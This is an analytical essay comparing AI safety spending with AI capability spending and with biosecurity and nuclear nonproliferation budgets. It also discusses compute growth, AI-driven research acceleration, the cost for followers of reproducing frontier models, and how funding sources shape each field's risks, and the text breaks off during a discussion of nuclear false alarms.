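The leading AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to estimate safety's share of their research from what they publish, but its author warns that the estimate may have little to do with the real share. A company can do safety work without publishing it, or release a lot of research that costs little.

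Even a modest share of a large company's budget could exceed everything donors give to AI safety. Anthropic's personnel costs were running at $6.8 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that went to people working on safety, it would be about $680 million a year, before any computing costs. The tenth is only an assumption, but estimates of total safety spending depend heavily on such figures, which companies keep private.

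It is also hard to say which work counts as AI safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do something dangerous and easier to sell, so a company could count all of the cost as safety spending or none of it.

*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* puts American spending on AI safety at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but gives no source. (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied many of the field's donors.) The estimate is plausible if companies spend at least as much as donors do.

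### How large is the gap in AI?

If $100 billion is spent on AI capability and $250 million to $400 million on safety, capability spending is 250 to 400 times safety spending. One claim in circulation uses these figures but puts the ratio at 10,000 to 1, which would require safety spending of only $10 million, about what Schmidt Sciences alone gave in 2025.

The widest definition of capability spending counts all capital expenditure by the five largest American data-centre builders, which was $381 billion in 2025. The ratio of that sum to the $554 million from donors is about 690 to 1. But those data centres also serve advertising, ordinary cloud customers and smaller AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power for their AI development and products at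 the end of 2025. Counting half of the capital expenditure lowers the ratio to about 345 to 1.

A narrower definition counts only what leading developers pay for computing. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $23.1 billion on computing in 2025, 42 times what donors gave. This still includes the cost of answering customers' questions. Counting only the final training of each model would be too narrow, because it leaves out experiments. According to Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute*, final training runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

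The ratio falls again if safety spending includes what companies do themselves.

| Capability spending in 2025 | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of five companies, $381 billion | Donors, $554 million | 690 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI companies, $345 billion | Donors, $554 million | 620 to 1 |
| Half of the capital expenditure, $190 billion | Donors, $554 million | 345 to 1 |
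| OpenAI and Anthropic's computing, $23.1 billion | Donors, $554 million | 42 to 1 |
| Capital expenditure of five companies, $381 billion | All American safety work, $1–2 billion | 190–380 to 1 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's computing, $23.1 billion | All American safety work, $1–2 billion | 12–23 to 1 |

The ratios based on computing bills are better for judging whether safety research is keeping up with the most advanced models. The larger ratios show how little of the money put into AI goes to protection. On the widest definition, the ratio would fall from 690:1 to about 450:1, because the five companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about twice the 2025 figure, while expected donations have more than tripled.

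### Biosecurity

The American government pays companies to develop and supply medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and tests for biological, chemical or nuclear threats. Few patients need a smallpox or anthrax treatment in a normal year, so a company could not recover its costs without a government order. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) funds development, and Project BioShield funds purchases of the products for emergencies. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) runs both.

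According to ASPR, Congress gave BARDA $1,050 million and BioShield $850 million for fiscal 2026, slightly more than in 2025. The Trump administration proposed large cuts for 2027. The table's figures are in millions of dollars and come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

| Programme | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 |
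| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 |
| Preparing hospitals and health services | 307 | 30 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | 10 | 327 |
| Staff and management (new line) | none | 290 |
| Whole agency, including smaller programmes | 3,693 | 3,337 |

BARDA's budget would fall by 38 percent, or about 28 percent if you exclude the roughly $105 million that would move to the new line for staff. The increase for pandemic preparedness appears to pay mainly for making medicines and their ingredients in the United States. That would help in a pandemic that disrupted trade, but it does not replace research on new vaccines. The administration also wants to end the main grants that prepare hospitals for emergencies, worth $240 million a year, and the Medical Reserve Corps, which organises more than 260,000 volunteers for $6 million.

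Congress had not passed a health budget for 2027 by late November, so the proposed cuts had not taken effect.

CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes a plan the agencies published in July 2026, which would cost $53.5 billion over fiscal 2027 to 2029, compared with about $20 billion if funding stayed flat. BARDA's share would be $33.2 billion, including $13.7 billion in 2027, for which the administration had requested $654 million. The two 2027 figures probably do not cover the same programmes, because CIDRAP gives BARDA's 2026 funding as $1.8 billion, but the gap between them is far too large for this to explain.

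The plan reflects the agencies' professional judgement of what they need, and agencies have an interest in asking for more. Prashant Yadav, an expert on countermeasures at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the plan also lacked a coherent strategy. He said that agencies with overlapping duties compete, so they would struggle to set priorities if Congress provided only part of the money.

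Countermeasures, the stockpile and influenza work together received $3.2 billion in 2026. The NIH received $47.2 billion for public medical research, about 15 times as much as this protective work. The 15 largest drug companies' combined research budgets for 2023 were about 50 times as much.

### Nuclear nonproliferation

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, requested $2.39 billion for nonproliferation in fiscal 2027 and about 11 times as much, $27.4 billion, for weapons. In the regular 2026 budget, weapons received about 9 times as much. The proposed $7.1 billion increase for weapons is about three times the nonproliferation request. Weapons would take about 84 percent of the agency's money, according to *DOE's FY27 Budget Request*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists.

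The nonproliferation total would rise by 1 percent, but NNSA wants 26 percent less for securing nuclear and radioactive materials and 19 percent less for removing weapons-usable material and reducing its use in civilian facilities. It wants 29 percent more for counterterrorism and for responding to nuclear emergencies. Excluding counterterrorism, emergency response and old pension costs, nonproliferation would get $1.69 billion, 10 percent less than in 2026, and the ratio would be 16 to 1.

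The ratio is even higher if capability spending includes missiles, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of all American nuclear forces at $65.9 billion in 2025, about 27 times the NNSA's nonproliferation budget that year. That ratio slightly overstates the gap, because the State and Defense departments also pay for some nonproliferation work.

Private donors give very little by comparison. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that they spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues. About $15 million of that came from the MacArthur Foundation, which was leaving the field. In 2025, AI safety donors gave almost 12 times the $47 million annual total.

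MacArthur began funding work on international security in 1984. After 2015, its nuclear programme aimed to end the production and stockpiling of material for weapons. A 2021 evaluation found no clear path to that goal in the time the foundation had allowed, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. MacArthur made $30 million in final grants and planned to end its nuclear funding after 2023.

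As of 2022, the main remaining funders were the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund. Longview Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety, planned to give about $10 million a year. Even with that money, Toma expected the field to have about $5 million a year less than before, and feared that many experts would leave for other work.

Small grants can have a large effect when the work they fund persuades governments to act. Researchers funded by MacArthur helped to create the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. MacArthur could not have paid for that itself. But such successes are hard to predict or measure, which may be why MacArthur, which wanted a clear path to its goal, stopped making grants in this field.

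### Why the three ratios are not directly comparable

| Field | Capability spending | Protective spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025 | Capital expenditure of five companies | Donations for AI safety | 690 to 1 |
| Biotechnology, 2026 | NIH budget | Federal countermeasures and stockpile | 15 to 1 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2027 request | NNSA weapons budget | NNSA nonproliferation budget | 11 to 1 |

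The rows of this table compare different kinds of spending, so they do not show that AI is 60 times as neglected as nuclear weapons. The NNSA's weapons budget pays for weapons, while most NIH research has no harmful use and some of it directly helps to fight epidemics. AI capital expenditure pays for a general-purpose technology, and only some of its uses are dangerous. The AI row also compares corporate spending with private donations, whereas the other two rows compare items in the American federal budget.

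The ratios also depend on which spending counts as protection. The NNSA counts the $1.3 billion it spends guarding its sites as weapons spending. If that counted as protection, the nuclear ratio would fall from 11 to 7. The AI ratio would fall even more if companies published what they spend on safety.

The need for protection does not rise in proportion to spending on capabilities. Guarding a tonne of plutonium costs about the same whether the government builds ten new warheads or a hundred. A better way to judge protective spending is to ask how much harm another dollar would prevent.

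### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical American who chooses how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. This person is selfish and puts no value on future generations. In the model, the danger arrives once, after ten years, and anyone who survives it lives out a normal life.

The best amount to spend is the point where another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra safety it could buy. Jones writes this condition as

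*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

- *s* is the share of income spent on safety.
- *η* is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent.
- *δ* is the risk of extinction.
- *V* is the value of the person's remaining life, divided by a year's consumption.

American regulators value a life at about $10 million, and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so *V* is about 180. If the risk is 1 percent and *η* is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones treats this as a low estimate of the share of GDP to spend each year.

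For a fuller answer he has to say how the risk falls as spending rises:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

Here *x* is spending, *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the part of the risk that spending can remove, and *α* sets how quickly spending removes it. In the main case, the risk starts at 1 percent and spending can remove half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and spending another year's GDP removes half of what remains of that part.

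The best choice in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The next table shows the results when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
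| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Person also values one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Spending is highest when safety work is moderately effective, because there is little reason to fund work that achieves little, and a smaller sum can remove most of the risk if the work is very effective.

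Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, at least 150 times estimated current American safety spending. *The non-EA argument* adds some concern for strangers, based on what countries spend on foreign aid to save lives, which raises the low estimate from 1.8 to about 4 percent.

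### A problem with the size of the result

The spending in Jones's main result would cost more than it is worth by his own valuation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost in ten-year periods, so a sacrifice that lasts ten years counts as if it lasted one. If the model counts the cost of all ten years and nothing else changes, the best level of spending in the main case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent, and the best level reaches about 8 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 percent. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers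 that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though these estimates covered a period much longer than ten years.

The case for spending more than today can be made without the full model. Jones values a life ten years from now at $7.5 million, because people will then have fewer years left. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $9,100, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least 0.12 percentage points. Another $1.8 billion a year, about what donors expect to give in 2026, would cost each American $53 over ten years and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by at least 1 in 140,000.

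### Can money buy safety?

Even 1 in 140,000 is a guess about what safety research can achieve, because nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces the risk of extinction. Jones therefore chose a wide range for the effectiveness of spending. In about a third of his runs, the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it.

Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that during the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent. It is much less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Experienced safety researchers are also scarce, and AI companies compete to hire them, so a sudden increase to $310 billion a year would mostly raise pay or fund weak projects. This shortage is a stronger argument against spending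 1 percent of GDP immediately than against steady growth from today's level.

Lashkari also questions the risk estimates used in the model. People tend to be poor at estimating the chances of very unlikely events, and critics of the survey say that its questions encourage respondents to think about disaster. If the estimates are unreliable, a government may want to prepare for the worst plausible one instead of the average, which would favour more spending. Jones's model also assumes that the plan is fixed at the start, but a government may learn more about the danger before it arrives.

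Chevalier doubts that governments would pay so much, and tests this by looking at spending on asteroid defense, since asteroids could also kill everyone. By her rough calculation, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids, and has halved the risk of a devastating impact. That lowered each American's chance of dying over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000, which amounts to preventing about 4,100 expected deaths nationwide. The government paid about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the value Jones uses. Europe spends about half as much per person, and other countries spend almost nothing.

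In a 2023 poll, 60 percent of Americans said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Chevalier suggests that voters find it hard to judge whether spending on very unlikely disasters is high enough, and that AI spending is even harder to judge because experts disagree about the odds. She also notes that engineers know how to deflect an asteroid, while nobody has an equally well-defined way to make AI safe.

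Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The tax would also make AI more expensive to build, which may reduce the risk as much as the research does. Lashkari observes that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how AI is developed, so any resulting delay to useful AI counts as a downside of safety measures. Jones's model leaves out this downside because it assumes that AI advances at the same pace however much people spend on safety.

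## How spending changes the speed at which risk arrives

Spending can make a danger arrive sooner in two ways. It can speed up the most advanced work, so that someone reaches a dangerous capability earlier. It can also lower the follower cost, which is what a later party pays to reproduce that capability. A capability can be developed quickly but spread slowly. The United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years after scientists discovered fission, yet 80 years later only nine states have nuclear weapons. In AI, the leaders advance quickly and the follower cost also falls quickly.

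### How fast effective compute grows

Developers improve AI models mainly by training them with more computing power and by using that power better. Effective compute combines the two. It is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, effective compute triples even though the chips are the same. Its growth has three sources:

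growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in chip performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier. Together, these figures imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 each year. Epoch's direct estimate for leading language models is a factor of 5, with a likely range of 4 to 6.

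Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. A widely used 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues is that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 each year, with a range of 1.5 to 64. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho gives a new best guess of 10 and thinks the true figure is probably between 2 and 50. This guess includes post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into one that can reason and follow instructions. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of 1.6 each year for models of a fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data.

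The table shows what these estimates imply, using 5.2 times a year for training compute.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute now grows each year | Time to grow tenfold | Yearly growth if spending stays flat | Time to grow tenfold if spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 8 times | 13 months | 2.4 times | 32 months |
| 2 times | 10 times | 12 months | 3 times | 25 months |
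| 3 times | 16 times | 10 months | 4.5 times | 18 months |
| 10 times | 52 times | 7 months | 15 times | 10 months |
| 50 times | 261 times | 5 months | 75 times | 6 months |

If developers spent the same amount on training every year and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. The faster algorithms improve, the less difference a halt in spending growth makes.

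A rough check favours the lower estimates. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI tests into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold. At that rate, 16-fold annual growth in effective compute should add 18 points a year, and 52-fold growth should add 26. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. But the 6.5-point figure comes from comparing models that differ in many ways, so this check isn't conclusive.

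### If spending stops growing

The table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if spending stayed flat. They might improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and at OpenAI such experiments use far more of it than final training runs do.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this dependence with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

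yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the computing power used for experiments. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder improvements become to find. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If computing power for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast.

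Under this model, flat spending would slow AI much more than the table suggests. Computing power would grow by a factor of only 1.49 a year, about a quarter of its present rate on a logarithmic scale. Annual algorithmic gains would fall from a factor of 3 to 1.3, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.9 a year. Effective compute would take about three and a half years to grow tenfold, compared with 10 months now and 18 months if algorithms were unaffected.

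Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes half the time. In 2025, OpenAI projected that its computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it would reach a one-month horizon seven years later than on the existing trend.

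The model fits two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, fairly well, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive. It fits recent history poorly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since. Progress in capabilities did not slow with it. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best models have gained 14 index points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A new idea can evidently outweigh slower growth in computing power for a year or two.

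Some ideas become useful only with more computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the innovations they tested produced less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as models get larger. Replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at one scale and 26 at a scale 30 times larger. Their largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the training runs they wanted to explain, so the result depends on a long extrapolation.

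Larger budgets also take longer to turn into computing power. A developer can rent $30 million of computing power almost at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years to build, and that a new $300 billion programme of advanced chip factories would take four to five. Doubling a budget of this size mostly adds computing power several years later.

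### When AI does the research

Spending would matter less if AI systems could do much of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. More capable AI makes research more productive, research improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. The process sustains itself if

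*r* × *p* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent.
- *p* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the capabilities index.
- *c* is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises 2.7-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and *c* at 6.5. With these values, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each index point made research at least 15 percent (1/6.5) more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 percent to meet that threshold.

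The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help, so a fourfold gain would be 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

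The conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the true rate is 10 times a year, as Ho guesses, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls from 15 percent to 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If the rate is 1.6 times, the threshold rises to 36 percent. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have helped more than the early ones. Two METR staff members who co-wrote the paper describe the calculation as very loose in a note on an earlier version (METR 2026), and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

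Better evidence on productivity would help, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small.

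Other company figures show heavy use of AI but don't measure how much faster research has become. The median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid AI computing in February 2026 but about $600 a day by late August, or about $150,000 over a working year, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

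AI's contribution has looked smaller in direct tests. METR based one test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. A 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve an already fast version, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison holds, their early gains could come quickly and then fade.

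Newer models may do better, but outsiders have trouble checking. METR published an assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic in November 2026. Globaia reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. Also in November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch's office met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

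### From fission to the bomb

Nuclear weapons went from discovery to use faster than most drugs reach the market. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The American government spent heavily on the work for only about half of that time. Its first grant, in early 1940, was $6,000, and spending rose sharply after the army took charge in 1942.

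More money in 1939 might not have produced an atomic bomb much sooner, because nobody yet knew whether one small enough to carry was possible. British scientists did not make a convincing case for one until 1941. After that, money saved time by letting the Manhattan Project pursue several approaches at once, where a cheaper programme would have tested them one after another. The project built its enrichment plants and plutonium reactors at the same time, and DuPont began work on the full-size reactors at Hanford before a pilot reactor had run.

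After the war, spending produced one more large increase in explosive power. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Most later spending went to more weapons and better ways to deliver them. The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

A few hundred warheads could already destroy a country's main cities, so a hundredfold increase in warheads did not make nuclear war a hundred times as dangerous. Delivery systems changed the danger more. A bomber took hours to reach the Soviet Union, while a long-range missile took about 30 minutes, which left leaders little time to find out whether a warning was false.

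### Drug research and Operation Warp Speed

*Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950, falling roughly 80-fold over 60 years. A later analysis by Ringel and colleagues found that the decline stopped around 2010.

The decline happened even though many research tools became far cheaper. Cheaper laboratory work saves little if the drug then fails in patients. Scannell and colleagues argue that each new drug has to improve on all the earlier ones, many of which are now cheap, and that regulators demand more evidence than they once did. They also suspect that companies came to rely too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against single targets.

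Slow progress in medicine is poor evidence that biological threats develop slowly. A medicine has to help patients without harming them, and its maker has to prove this to a regulator. Someone making a weapon needs no approval and does not care about side effects. Cheaper tools could therefore speed up harmful work more than they speed up medicine.

Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, showed how much time public money can save. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the United States authorised the first vaccine 11 months later. The government had committed roughly $18 billion by the end of 2020. It agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked, and it gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and placed an advance order.

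Like the Manhattan Project, the programme paid for work before anyone knew whether it would be useful. Companies built factories and made doses while trials were running. Private investors would normally avoid this because a failed trial makes the doses worthless. The government also backed several candidate vaccines at once. It promised Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion, but their vaccine fell behind and never reached American patients.

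Even with ample funding, Covid-19 vaccine developers had to wait for evidence. Pfizer and Moderna began their largest trials in late July 2020 and had results by mid-November, partly because so many people were catching the virus that differences between the vaccinated and placebo groups appeared quickly. The companies also relied on years of publicly funded research into related coronaviruses. Governments and donors have spent billions of dollars since the 1980s trying to develop an HIV vaccine, but there is still none because scientists do not know how to produce lasting protection against HIV.

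### The falling cost of following

A follower in AI can train a similar model, pay to use someone else's, or download one. Training gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. The table shows what it would cost to repeat a training run that costs $1 billion today if chip performance per dollar keeps improving by a factor of 1.49 a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
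|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $336 million | $113 million | $38 million |
| 3 times | $224 million | $50 million | $11 million |
| 10 times | $67 million | $4.5 million | $0.3 million |

The cost may fall even faster for a developer that only wants to catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least computation used to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. One reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. An early distilled model kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training computation. But distillation requires a better model to copy, so it helps followers more than leaders. Followers also have to pay for staff and failed experiments, which these figures omit.

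The price of using AI has fallen at a similar rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI gives a wider range, from 9 to 900, depending on the score. Developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, so the price of equally useful work has probably fallen more slowly.

The cheapest way to get a capable model is to download an open one. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of leading models is usually available on a consumer's own computer within a year. Once people have copies of an open model, its developer cannot take them back.

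If AI spending stopped growing, the leading developers' progress would slow before the fall in the cost of reproducing their models did. With algorithms still improving threefold a year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $50 million to reproduce in two years. The halt in spending growth would delay more dangerous models but do little to limit existing capabilities to a few developers.

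Biology's tools have also become cheaper, though more slowly. The next table uses figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute for reading DNA and rounded market prices for writing it.

| Capability | Earlier cost | Later cost | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | $95 million (2001) | $525 (2022) | 1.8 times |
| Writing DNA, per letter | About $10 (2000) | Under $0.10 (late 2010s) | 1.3 times |
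| Reaching a given AI test score | Varies | Varies | 5 to 10 times |
| Building a first nuclear weapon | Billions of dollars | Hundreds of millions to billions | No clear trend |

In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Its members were experienced virologists with a well-equipped laboratory. The price of DNA was no longer the main obstacle, but the skill needed to use it had not become easier to acquire as fast as DNA had become cheaper.

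A country's first nuclear weapon costs much less than the Manhattan Project did, because the country doesn't have to try every method. In 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a small reactor and plutonium plant, enough for about one bomb a year, would cost $120 million to $300 million. South Africa's government said its six bombs had cost 700 to 800 million rand, or a few hundred million dollars. But Iraq spent billions before 1991 and never completed a bomb.

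Building a first bomb has not become faster either. The Soviet Union tested one four years after starting its full-scale effort in 1945, helped by spies in the Manhattan Project. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) lists seven states that started dedicated programmes before 1970, all of which succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans blames poor management, but export controls and inspections also made materials harder to get.

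The short lag between leading and open AI models leaves little time to prepare. If a leading model made it much easier to start an epidemic, an open model with the same ability might appear about four months later, whereas the fastest vaccine in history took 11 months.

### When capability does not lead to harm

A model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. The novices tried laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic code. Some, chosen at random, could use AI models, while the others could use only ordinary internet sources.

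Only 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Chance could easily explain this difference of about four people against five, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

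These results apply to novices using models from mid-2025. The best models have probably gained about 20 index points since then, if they kept improving at Epoch's rate. A trained biologist might also benefit more than a novice, because someone with practical skills can make better use of advice. The trial is good evidence that models with high test scores did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025, but weak evidence about what beginners could do with a current model.

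Groups with money and motive have failed before because of practical difficulties. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and large funds, and tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. When it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, nobody fell ill, because it had used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. Its chemical weapons worked better, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people. If an AI model had helped the cult find its mistake with the anthrax, the 1993 attack could have been far more dangerous.

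Some governments that could have nuclear weapons choose not to. Japan has the engineers and many tonnes of separated plutonium but no nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs. When only a few dozen governments face this choice, others can watch, threaten or reassure each one. This is much harder when thousands of groups can afford the follower cost, because one may want to do harm even if nearly all the others do not.

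## How the source of the money shapes the kind of risk

The people who pay for a technology decide what it should do, which affects who can use it, who can stop it and how it is most likely to cause harm. States buy nuclear weapons to deter their enemies, so the main dangers are war, accidents and the spread of weapons to new states. In biotechnology, patients and insurers pay for cures, and the dangers are misuse of the same tools, laboratory accidents and secret state programmes. AI customers want systems that do many kinds of work with little supervision, so an ordinary sale can lead to misuse or loss of control.

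| | Nuclear weapons | Medicines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers want | To deter an attack | To treat a disease | To get work done cheaply |
| What developers build | Weapons that survive an attack and launch quickly | Drugs, and general tools for finding them | General systems that act on their own |
| Who can use it | A few leaders and their forces | Patients use the drugs, but many laboratories have the tools | Anyone with an account or a copy of an open model |
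| Who can stop it | Leaders and legislatures | Regulators and investors, at each stage | Company boards, and governments if they have the laws |
| Main dangers | War, accidents, new nuclear states | Misused tools, accidents, secret programmes | Misuse by customers, loss of control |

### Nuclear weapons and readiness

A nuclear weapon deters an enemy only if it would survive a first strike and work on command. Governments therefore buy submarines that can hide at sea and missiles that can launch within minutes, and this readiness makes false alarms dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

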